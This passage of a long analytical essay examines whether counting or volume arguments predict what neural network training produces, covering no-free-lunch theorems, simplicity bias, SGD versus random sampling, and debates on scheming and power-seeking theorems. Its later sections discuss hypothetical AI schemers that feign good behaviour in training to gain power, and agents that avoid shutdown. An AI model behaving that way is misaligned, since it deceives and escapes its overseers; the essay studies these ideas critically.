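Each answer is correct for some way of producing chords. Two spins of a pointer give the first answer, and long straws thrown from far away onto a small circle give the second. Specifying how the chords are produced resolves the paradox, but the probability then comes from knowledge of that process rather than from indifference. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) reports that philosophers and statisticians long ago abandoned the uniform distribution as an objective choice under ignorance.

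### Learning on real problems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that under a uniform distribution over all possible problems, every learning algorithm on average predicts unseen cases no better than chance.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. An algorithm is any rule that turns the past days into a prediction, so there are $2^7 = 128$ algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every algorithm is wrong half the time on average, including the one that always expects the opposite of what has happened so far.

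The theorem is correct, but the uniform distribution already assumes that learning is impossible. After two tasty mornings, a third tasty morning is exactly as likely as a bad one, and the same would be true after a thousand. Spreading the uncertainty evenly over something else changes this. Suppose the oatmeal is tasty with some unknown fixed probability $q$, and $q$ is uniform between 0 and 1. After two tasty mornings, the probability of a third is

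$$\frac{\int_0^1 q^3\,dq}{\int_0^1 q^2\,dq} = \frac{3}{4}$$

so the past is now informative. Both distributions are "indifferent", one between histories and the other between values of $q$.

Wolpert argued that anyone who trusts an algorithm has to show that the real distribution of problems favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution, or even the assumption that a distribution generates the problems at all. They still accept that for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well, a weaker conclusion that requires no measure.

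The problems people give to learning algorithms are nothing like uniform draws. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure this by how far a computer can compress the data. Among all strings of a given length, at most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ have a description at least $k$ bits shorter than the string, so saving at least 101 bits is rarer than one in $10^{30}$. They used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections and of most of the tables they tried, and saved far more bits than chance would allow. Networks designed for photographs also learned to make predictions from tables of unrelated data, such as airline delays, after the researchers rearranged the tables into images.

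Learnable problems are therefore extremely common among the problems people have, though they are extremely rare among all problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that the theorem's conclusion also depends on the measure, because some algorithms do better than others on average if simple problems get more weight.

### Cumulative selection

Some creationists use rarity to argue that evolution could not have produced living things. They count the possible sequences of a protein, estimate that only one in $10^{77}$ or one in $10^{150}$ would work, and conclude that chance could never have found one. SE Gyges describes this argument in *Counting Arguments and AI* before criticizing arguments about the goals of AI.

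The calculation assumes the whole protein appeared in a single random draw. Mutations are random, but organisms with harmful ones leave fewer descendants, and each generation starts from the survivors of the last. Suppose only the fitter half of each generation reproduces, and mutation favours no region of the space. Each round of selection can then at most double the density relative to the base measure. After 500 generations, which can take bacteria less than a month, $M$ can be as large as $2^{500}$, or about $3 \times 10^{150}$, which is enough to offset even the smaller of the two fractions.

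A large permitted $M$ doesn't show that evolution will reach any particular target. Selection can favour only variants that exist, so there must be a path of small changes along which each step is at least tolerable. SE Gyges points out that working parts tend to resemble other working parts. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% alike, so altering one to get the other is far easier than assembling it from nothing. Whether evolution can find a protein depends on such paths, and depends little on the number of useless proteins elsewhere in the space.

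### What a genericity argument needs

A genericity argument supports a prediction about a particular system if it meets five conditions:

1. Its author specifies the space of possible systems, the base measure and the property without tailoring them to the case.
2. The property has measure zero, or a small measure whose size is known at least roughly.
3. Evidence about the process, and not mere ignorance, shows that $M$ times this measure is small. If the measure is zero, it is enough that the outcome distribution has a density.
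4. The evidence covers everything the process does up to the time of the prediction, including any friction, descent or selection after the initial random draw.
5. The probabilities take account of whatever else is known about the system, such as who prepared it and for what purpose.

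## How training changes the relevant probabilities

A genericity argument about trained models needs the distribution of what training produces. Hägele and colleagues instead considered the space of all dynamical systems, which no developer samples. At least four measures could lie behind a phrase like "most possible AIs":

- a measure over all dynamical systems
- the distribution from which developers draw a network's initial parameters
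- the distribution over functions that those random parameters produce
- the outcome distribution over trained networks

Only the outcome distribution gives the probability that a trained model pursues goals. Nobody can write that distribution down for a large network, so researchers study simpler ones and ask how much they reveal about it.

### From parameters to functions

Drawing a network's parameters at random makes some functions more likely than others, because many parameter settings compute the same function and some functions have far more settings than others. For example, take a network with one input $x$, which is 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if $wx + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $w$ and $b$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The network can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and flip the input. A uniform draw over functions would give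 each a probability of 1/4, but a random draw of parameters gives each constant function 3/8 and each of the others 1/8. The sign of $b$ determines the output for $x = 0$, and the sign of $w + b$ determines it for $x = 1$. These signs tend to agree because both quantities include $b$, which makes the constant functions more likely.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the same effect in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. The parameter-function map in the title is the rule that takes each parameter setting to the function it computes. Seven such inputs allow 128 cases and therefore $2^{128}$ functions, nearly all of which this network can express. The researchers drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each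 function came up. The frequencies fitted a simple law, in which the $r$th most common function has probability

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}}$$

The law gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. If it also holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. A uniform draw would give every function a probability of $3 \times 10^{-39}$. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten each function's list of outputs. Changing the distribution of the parameters had very little effect.

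A property can therefore be vanishingly rare among functions and quite common among random networks, before any training has taken place.

### A descent in a hundred dimensions

Training can change the probabilities even more. Suppose a model has 100 parameters, and its loss is half the squared distance from the best setting, which we place at the origin. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps,

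$$x' = -x, \qquad x(t) = e^{-t}x(0)$$

Each coordinate starts as an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so the model typically starts at a distance of about 10, with a loss of about 50. To start within 0.1 of the minimum, all hundred coordinates would have to be tiny at once. The squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, which gives

$$\Pr\big(|x(0)| \le 0.1\big) \approx \frac{0.005^{50}}{50!} \approx 3 \times 10^{-180}$$

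At time $t$, the model is within 0.1 of the minimum if it started within $0.1e^t$.

| Time | Required starting distance | Chance of being within 0.1 of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 0.1 | about $3 \times 10^{-180}$ |
| 4 | at most 5.5 | about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| 4.6 | at most 9.9 | about 0.49 |
| 5 | at most 14.8 | about $1 - 5 \times 10^{-11}$ |

The chance of being exactly at the minimum is zero at every time in the table, because a model can only be there if it started there. This holds well beyond the example, since smooth, reversible flows never turn a set of volume zero into a set with positive volume. Claims that a set has measure exactly zero therefore remain true after any finite amount of gradient flow. But they don't matter for most purposes, because a model at a distance of 0.1 from the minimum is as good as perfect. Its loss is 0.005, one ten-thousandth of what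 it typically started with.

The claim that would matter, that even near-optimal models take up a tiny volume, is true of the starting distribution but false by time 5. The density bound from the previous section does not indicate this change, because by then the density at the minimum has risen by a factor of $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$.

A property with small positive measure can stay unlikely even after training. Suppose the loss depends on only 50 of the coordinates. Training never changes the other 50, so the chance of being within 0.1 of the origin never rises above about $2 \times 10^{-83}$, even though the loss goes to zero just as before. Training makes a rare property likely only if the loss depends on that property or on something correlated with it.

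*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes the cases in between. If the loss has curvature $h$ in some direction, the spread of the models in that direction shrinks as $e^{-ht}$ over training time $t$. At time 5, less than 1% of the initial spread remains if the curvature is 1, but 95% remains if it is 0.01. After a finite amount of training, the outcome distribution therefore depends on both the loss and the random initialization.

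### Training as a filter

Another way to idealize training is as a filter. Draw networks at random, keep those that pass some test, and throw away the rest. This is Bayesian conditioning. If $P(f)$ is the probability that a random network computes the function $f$, and $S$ is the event that the network passes, then

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

Suppose the network with one input must output 1 when the input is 0. "Always 1" and "flip the input" both pass this test. Random networks compute "always 1" three times as often as "flip the input", and conditioning on passing preserves that ratio, so a network that passes has a 75% chance of computing "always 1". Half of all random networks pass, so conditioning doubles the probability of each function. In general, if a fraction $p$ of random networks pass a test, conditioning on passing raises the probability of any property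 by a factor of at most $1/p$, so a test that very few networks pass can make very rare properties common.

Suppose that one random network in $10^{12}$ pursues a goal, and that such networks pass a demanding test with probability 0.9. Suppose also that one in a hundred is a collection of heuristics, separate rules of thumb that each handle some situations without aiming at an overall outcome. Networks of any other kind fail the test. Before the test, a random network is ten billion times more likely to be a collection of heuristics than to pursue a goal.

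If collections of heuristics pass with probability $10^{-15}$, the odds among the networks that pass are

$$\frac{10^{-12} \times 0.9}{10^{-2} \times 10^{-15}} = 90{,}000$$

to one in favour of goal pursuit. If they pass with probability $10^{-6}$, the same calculation gives about 11,000 to one against. The networks that pursue goals are equally rare and equally good at the test in both cases. Only the performance of their competitors has changed. The two explanations are equally likely when heuristics pass about nine times in a hundred billion.

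Suppose a test consists of separate cases, and a random collection of heuristics has an even chance of passing each one, independently. Its chance of passing twenty cases is about $10^{-6}$, and its chance of passing fifty is about $10^{-15}$. From the 34th case on, a system that has passed every case is more likely to be goal-directed than to be a collection of heuristics. But real cases are seldom independent. The rules that let a collection handle twenty kinds of problem may also handle the next thirty, and then the extra cases rule out few more collections.

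The example counts against arguing that training won't produce goal-pursuing systems because they are rare, and against arguing that their rarity is irrelevant because training selects for competence. Rarity still matters after selection. If the prior probability of goal pursuit were $10^{-24}$ instead of $10^{-12}$, heuristics would be about eleven million times as likely as goal pursuit, even in the case with the hard test. But the effect of rarity depends on how often the alternatives pass the test, which can't be determined by measuring volume in the space of dynamical systems.

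### Comparing gradient descent with random guessing

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the noisy form of gradient descent, or a close relative, not by filtering random networks. The filter is a good model of training only if SGD favours the same networks, among all those that fit the data, as random guessing would. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume something like this to draw conclusions about trained networks from random ones.

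Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained it on 10,000 images until it got all of them right, then recorded how it labelled 100 new images. They repeated this from a million random starts. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, ways to label the 100 images, and a network that fits the training images could in principle produce any of them. For comparison, they drew a million labellings from an estimate of what random guessing would give. They couldn't run the guessing itself, so they used an approximation that becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide.

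The two distributions agreed closely. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average labelling has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. SGD mislabelled 1.88% of the new images on average, and the estimate for random guessing was 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the network's good performance comes mainly from the parameter-function map and that SGD has smaller effects.

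For a debate about rare systems, though, the second-order effects could be important. A million runs will usually miss any outcome with a probability well below one in a million, so the experiment could not show whether SGD and random guessing agree about such outcomes. The two already disagreed somewhat near the limit of what it could detect. In 2.3% of the runs, SGD arrived at a labelling that never came up in the million draws used to approximate random guessing. Only 0.04% of the draws produced a labelling that SGD never reached.

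When there are few training examples, researchers can find networks that fit them by guessing parameters at random. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues kept drawing random parameters until a network classified every training example correctly. On new examples, these networks did about as well as networks trained by SGD, and so did networks trained by a search method that makes small changes without computing gradients. This suggested what Chiang and colleagues called the volume hypothesis, that networks that generalize well take up much more of the parameter space than networks that fit the training data equally well but generalize badly. If so, almost any method of fitting the data will find a network that generalizes well.

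Later results were mixed. Peleg and Hein repeated the guessing in 2024 with at most 32 training examples and found that the guessed networks did worse than networks trained with SGD. They attributed the earlier agreement to details of the initialization and the loss. By contrast, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026) used methods from molecular physics to estimate how much of the parameter space has each level of performance. At low training loss, the states that took up the most volume generally did better than the networks SGD found, especially when the networks were narrow.

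Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied image classifiers whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 parameters, so the number of possible networks is finite, and "most networks" has an exact meaning. Guessing is hopeless with hundreds of training images. Instead they used a method from statistical physics that wanders through the networks by flipping a few weights at a time. It accepts a move with probability

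$$\min\left(1, \frac{g_{\text{old}}}{g_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

where $g$ is the current estimate of how many networks have a given accuracy on the training and test images. The rule steers the walk towards rare levels of accuracy. The program keeps raising its estimate for each level it visits until the walk spends about equal time at all of them, and the estimates then show the relative numbers of networks. Some of these walks took more than 600 hours.

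The table gives the accuracy of the smallest network on new images. The first pair of columns is for handwritten digits and the second is for pictures of clothing. All the networks from random draws classified every training image correctly.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
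| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With 30 training images, gradient descent finds networks that are very unusual among those that fit the data and about twice as accurate as a typical one. The gap generally narrows with more data, though it is still 9 to 14 percentage points with 600 images. For a deeper network on the digits, it grew from about 8 points to 13 between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Their networks are tiny and have an unusual kind of weight, so these percentages can't be applied to a language model.

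### Volumes of trained networks

Language models are too large for this kind of counting, but it is possible to estimate the volume around one trained model. Scherlis and Belrose did so for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They started at its trained parameters, moved in random directions, and measured how far they could go before the model's predictions changed noticeably (by 0.01 nats on average, in a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). From the distances they estimated the probability that a random initialization would fall into this neighbourhood. The answer was about

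$$\frac{1}{10^{360{,}000{,}000}}$$

which is nearly twelve factors of ten for each parameter. The method tends to give values that are too low, because a few unusually long directions account for most of the volume and random sampling rarely hits them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error but do not know how much of it remains.

The figure is for networks that behave almost exactly like this one, and the set of all equally good language models must be larger. Still, drawing parameters at random will never produce a working language model, while training routinely does. So a tiny volume under the initialization distribution is, by itself, no evidence that training won't produce a given kind of network.

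Volumes could still be informative when one compares networks with the same training loss. For two regions $A$ and $B$ of the parameter space, Scherlis and Belrose write the odds that training ends in one and not the other as

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log \frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log \frac{\bar f(A)}{\bar f(B)}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the initialization distribution and $\bar f$ is the average factor by which training has raised the density in a region. If training treats all low-loss networks fairly, the last term is small and the volumes decide. Scherlis and Belrose think the strict version of this is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that the volume term outweighs the density term when $A$ and $B$ both have low training loss.

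One test of the volume hypothesis compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters. One was trained normally. The other had an extra loss term that encouraged mistakes on a separate set of images, so it fitted the ordinary training images but generalized badly. This "poisoned" network ended up with a smaller volume than the normal one, as the hypothesis predicts. However, it had the larger volume for much of the training. Its volume became the smaller of the two only after about 30,000 steps, when it also began to do markedly worse on images it had not trained on.

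The ranking of solutions by volume also changes with the training data, because adding data changes the loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that the solutions networks reach with a small dataset have the largest volume under that dataset's loss, although they generalize worse than the solutions reached with more data.

The genericity argument could be restated as the claim that goal-pursuing networks take up a small share of the volume of all networks that do well in training, weighted by the initialization distribution. This is a much better premise than one about all dynamical systems because it accounts for selection by training. But the experiments compared networks by simplicity and by accuracy on new images, and none measured the share that pursues goals.

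### Simplicity and the number of complex functions

A preference for simple functions has to be strong before it affects what a network learns, because complex functions greatly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ (roughly, the length in bits of the shortest description) grows as $2^K$. If a random network computes a particular function of complexity $K$ with probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and the network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. If the preference is even slightly weaker, complex functions are more likely overall.

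Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the strength of the preference for simplicity in networks with ten layers and seven yes-or-no inputs. Increasing the standard deviation $\sigma_w$ of the initial weights weakens the preference. With $\sigma_w = 1$, the preference came close to cancelling the greater number of complex functions. With $\sigma_w = 8$, a random network was still about $10^{25}$ times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average one. But so many of the $2^{128}$ possible functions are complex that these networks were exponentially more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one.

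The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 cases until they made no errors, and tested them on the rest. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them uniformly at random would do no better than chance on the test cases. Over 1,000 random starts, the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ usually settled on functions simpler than the true one, and those with $\sigma_w = 8$ on more complex functions. When the true function was simple, the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ made far fewer mistakes than those with $\sigma_w = 8$. When it was very complex, both did badly. Larger initial weights also made networks trained on digits and small photographs less accurate on new images, even though these networks classified every training image correctly.

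The number of possible functions with some property is little guide to how likely that property is unless we also know how much weight each function gets. Even a function favoured by a factor of $10^{25}$ will be unlikely if there are enough alternatives. Networks that pursue a goal might similarly have an advantage over those that follow long lists of heuristics, because the goal has a short description, but someone would have to show that this advantage is larger than the number of lists.

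### What fitting the data leaves open

The network with one input is simple enough that we can work out everything a training signal leaves undecided. The only training example is again that input 0 should give output 1. If we generate random networks and keep only those that fit this example, the probability of "always 1" is 75%. An alternative is to start from the same random parameters and train by gradient descent with very small steps, stopping as soon as the network gets the example right.

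Because the input is 0, the weight $w$ has no effect on the loss and never changes. Half the time, $b$ is already positive and training stops at once. In these cases the network computes "always 1" three times out of four. Otherwise $b$ rises until it is just above zero, and the output for input 1 then depends only on the sign of $w$, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Altogether,

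$$\Pr(\text{always 1}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{8}$$

or 62.5%. If the loss keeps rewarding more confident answers and training continues, $b$ goes on rising, eventually exceeds the size of $w$, and the probability of "always 1" approaches 100%. The initialization matters as well. If $w$ has a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1, filtering gives 54% instead of 75%. All of these procedures produce networks that fit the data perfectly, and the data cannot say which of the percentages is right.

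Larger networks show similar differences. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* studies grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it begins to get new ones right. It compares this delay to a liquid cooling too quickly and becoming a glass instead of a crystal, because gradient-based training can reach low loss so fast that the network gets stuck in a solution that does not generalize. A toy optimizer that explores the parameter space more evenly eliminated the delay.

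Networks that do equally well on new examples can still differ in ways that show up only later. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) took networks that had mastered a modular arithmetic task and made them memorize additional, noisy data. Networks trained with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, dropped to about 75% accuracy on the original task, while networks sampled according to volume kept about 95%. Testing the networks on the original task before the noisy training would not have revealed this difference.

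Goals could be another difference of this kind. One of the two reactor controllers has a fixed gain of 3, and the other works out its gain from the loss. A developer who has tested both only under the original conditions has not selected between them, however many tests there were. Which one training produces would then depend on its starting point and its path through parameter space. The same would be true of how consistent a model's remaining errors are, because, as Sohl-Dickstein noted, developers apply no meaningful pressure on that consistency.

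### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and deployment

Several kinds of selection act on a commercial language model, and they start from different distributions. Pretraining starts from random parameters and selects for predicting existing text. Because the text is already written, the model's guess about one word does not affect the words that follow, so pretraining does not directly reward steering events towards an outcome. It could still favour networks that represent goals, since much of the text is by or about people who pursue them. However, a network can represent someone's goal without having a goal itself, and the loss measures only its predictions.

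Reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs, so an output can earn reward for its effects, such as a program passing its tests or a long task ending in success. This puts more direct pressure on the model towards goal pursuit. Reinforcement learning also starts from a pretrained network, and useful behaviour is much less rare among networks close to that one than among random networks. *Iterative RandOpt* describes a method that adds random noise to the weights of a pretrained model, keeps the altered copies that do best on a task, combines their answers by majority vote, trains a single model to imitate the combination, and repeats. With OLMo-3-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, this reached 92.9% on a standard set of school mathematics problems and beat several established methods, including two common forms of reinforcement learning, for the same amount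 of computation. Random changes work here because pretraining has already done most of the selection, so a property's rarity among random networks is a poor guide to how hard it is to add at this stage.

In one common form of reinforcement learning, developers subtract a penalty for departing from the pretrained model. The best possible policy then has a formula that closely resembles Bayesian conditioning:

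$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives the response $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model is 1,000 times less likely to follow one strategy than another, but the rare strategy earns $10\beta$ more reward. The extra reward multiplies the rare strategy's odds relative to the common one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so after training the rare strategy is about 22 times as likely as the common one.

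This formula describes the result of a perfect search. In practice, the algorithm learns from the responses the model gives. If a strategy turns up once in $10^{12}$ attempts and training consists of a billion attempts, the strategy will almost certainly never occur during training, however much reward it would have received. Training can still produce it in stages, as evolution does, if partial versions are more common and also receive some reward.

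Finally, developers choose which models to release. This selection can use information that never entered the loss, such as safety tests, running costs and the preferences of trial customers. But it is weak compared with gradient descent. If a developer picks one of $n$ independently trained candidates, the model it releases can have a given property only if at least one candidate has it, so

$$\Pr(\text{released model has it}) \le n \Pr(\text{one candidate has it})$$

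When a developer chooses one of twenty candidate models to release, the choice supplies at most 4.3 bits of selection. A property with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each candidate therefore has at most a one-in-fifty-thousand chance of being in the released model. But the choice can easily determine whether the released model has a property that is already fairly common. If each candidate has a 5% chance of having the property, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty has it, and a developer who wants the property and can detect it will then release a model that has it.

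The effect grows when a developer builds each generation of models with the methods that worked best in the last. If the advantages carry over fully, ten rounds of choosing the best of twenty can raise the density by a factor of up to $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion. This matters even if the developer isn't looking for goal pursuit, as long as models that pursue goals do better on whatever the developer is looking for.

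## Arguments from what most possible goals or systems are like

Hägele and colleagues use the rarity of optimizers to cast doubt on one kind of danger. Other writers use similar reasoning to argue for danger. They claim that most goals an AI could have would lead it to deceive people or seek power, or that almost no possible AI is safe. As with the argument about optimizers, anyone making these arguments has to state the measure they are using and show that training samples the possibilities roughly as that measure does.

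### Counting arguments for scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines the worry that a model might be a schemer, meaning that it behaves well in training only to gain power later. He assumes that the model pursues goals and understands that it is in training, and asks which goal it is likely to have.

In the strict version of the counting argument, a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal that concerns the longer-term future. For example, a model that wants to fill the next century with paperclips and a model that wants to fill it with poetry both have a reason to do well now, so that developers don't change them. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among high-reward models, and we should expect training to select one. Carlsmith prefers a hazy version, while admitting that it is "not especially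 principled". In this version, there seem to be "lots of ways" to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid them.

Both versions compare only models that already do well in training, which is an advantage over arguments about all dynamical systems. But *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) shows that the same reasoning would wrongly lead us to expect neural networks to overfit, meaning that they do well only on their training examples. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, but an overfitted one can do anything on other examples, so more of the functions that fit the training examples are overfitted.

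Belrose and Pope apply this to a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The training set had 992 problems, and about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get all of them right. They say the share of these functions that also get more than half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard tools to compute. Logarithms give a rough figure of one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$, yet the trained network generalized.

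Networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to do so doesn't explain this either. The "poisoned" image classifier described earlier computed one, and Tom Goldstein and colleagues found others with parameters close to those of a normally trained network that classified 98.5% of new images correctly.

### Counting programs instead of functions

The AI researcher Alex Turner made a similar objection. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he reports that the safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said the argument had always been about parameter settings, or about programs weighted by their length.

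Hubinger's example is a set of points on a straight line. Only one function is the line, while many others pass through the points but differ from the line elsewhere. However, many *programs* compute the line, because irrelevant code can be added to a short program without changing what it computes. Suppose a 50-bit program computes the line and ignores everything after it, while any program that memorizes the points has to start with the same 200 bits of data. Among long random strings of bits, a fraction $2^{-50}$ start with the short program and a fraction $2^{-200}$ start with the data. Programs that compute the line therefore outnumber those that memorize the points by at least $2^{150}$ to one, however many ways the memorizing programs continue.

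Counted this way, most programs that fit the points generalize, so the overfitting example is no longer an objection. But it also no longer follows that most are schemers. Someone would have to show that schemers have shorter programs or take up more of the parameter space. They might, since a schemer can have a very simple goal. Carlsmith thinks that a simpler goal gives only a small advantage and that the extra reasoning required for scheming probably matters more. Belrose and Pope add that networks favour functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

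Turner doubts that anyone understands the parameter space well enough to estimate these volumes, and thinks program length on an idealized computer is irrelevant to neural networks. That goes a little too far, given the evidence that random networks favour simple functions. But nobody has measured how much of the parameter space leads to scheming.

### Bob's restaurant

Carlsmith defended the hazy version in reply to Belrose and Pope. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know nothing about his tastes. It seems reasonable to give a high probability to his having chosen a Chinese restaurant (counting each restaurant equally gives 91%). We then learn that Bob also played golf last week, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting would have misled us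 about the golf, but Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our view of the restaurant much. Similarly, learning that networks don't overfit need not make scheming improbable.

Networks generalize on a very wide range of tasks, so Belrose and Pope's evidence is more like seeing Bob pass over the most common option in dozens of cities than like a single round of golf. Carlsmith answers that they still have to say what training selects for and why schemers lack it. If training selects for models that behave the same way on new inputs as on old ones, a schemer may qualify, because it pursues the same goal on both.

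The analogy is also weak because the number of restaurants is better evidence than the number of goals. A city has a thousand Chinese restaurants because many people eat at them, so their number is evidence about where a stranger is likely to have gone. If a program had invented the restaurant names, the length of the list would not be evidence about where Bob went. A list of conceivable goals is much more like the invented names, since the number of goals of a given kind doesn't depend on how likely training is to produce them. The hazy argument still gives a reason not to assign scheming a negligible probability merely because no one has shown how it would arise, but it provides no way to choose between, say, 5% and 90%.

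### What "most reward functions" means

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved theorems about what is optimal for "most" reward functions. They defined "most" without using a measure on the space of all reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate the idea with Pac-Man in a follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose Pac-Man either runs into a ghost and dies, or survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. If these three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible reward functions.

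| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Four of the six rearrangements make survival optimal, and the same is true for any three different values. The set of all rearrangements of a reward function is called its orbit. "Most reward functions favour survival" means that in every orbit, at least as many members favour survival as favour death.

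This claim is well defined and avoids the difficulties of putting a uniform measure on an infinite space. It becomes a claim about probability only if all the rearrangements are equally likely. Pac-Man then survives with probability 2/3, whatever the three values are. If a designer always gives the ghost the highest reward, that probability is zero, though the theorem is still true.

The 2021 paper extends this to environments where an agent moves through many states. It defines the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn future reward from there:

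$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a randomly drawn reward function, $V^*_R(s)$ is the value of the best policy starting from $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each further step. Suppose the agent can move from $s$ to any of $k$ states and must then stay there forever, and that rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The formula then gives the average of the largest of $k$ rewards, which is $k/(k+1)$. With one option the power is 1/2, and with ten it is 10/11. A state in which the agent has been shut down leads only to itself, so its power is only 1/2. Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that if the options in one state include a relabelled copy of the options in another, the first has at least as much power for most distributions of reward. Optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

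Real agents aren't optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli show that the argument doesn't require optimality. It requires only that the decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that whenever some setting of its parameters makes it choose death, rearranging those parameters can make it choose survival. If each setting that leads to death can be rearranged into $n$ settings that lead to survival, and no two death settings give the same survival setting, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death. For example, a program might take a number from 1 to 6 and choose death only if the number is 1. The program doesn't maximize anything, but five of its six settings lead to survival. A program that always walks into the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

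Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, since developers want to be able to direct them at many tasks. That is plausible, but it concerns which settings are possible, not which ones developers will use. Similarly, how often cars leave the road depends on how people steer, even though most positions of the steering wheel would take a car off the road.

### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

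Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build an AI, so they describe what might happen if nobody used judgement in designing it.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems are about the wrong kind of power. An agent that wants to save the whales would like to be in a good position to save them, so it seeks power as Turner and colleagues define it, but the argument for catastrophe requires agents that want enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad reports a related result from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. *Instrumental Divergence* finds that if we assume little about what an agent wants, we can expect only a few general tendencies, which are to keep options open, to preserve its current aims, and to leave less of the future to chance. Even keeping options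 open need not threaten people, because disempowering them could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) considers what happens if developers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected, harmless states. An agent that enters Dreamland can move around inside it but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. In the Pac-Man example, splitting the ending in which the ghost catches Pac-Man into a hundred separately labelled endings cuts the probability of survival from 2/3 to 2/102.

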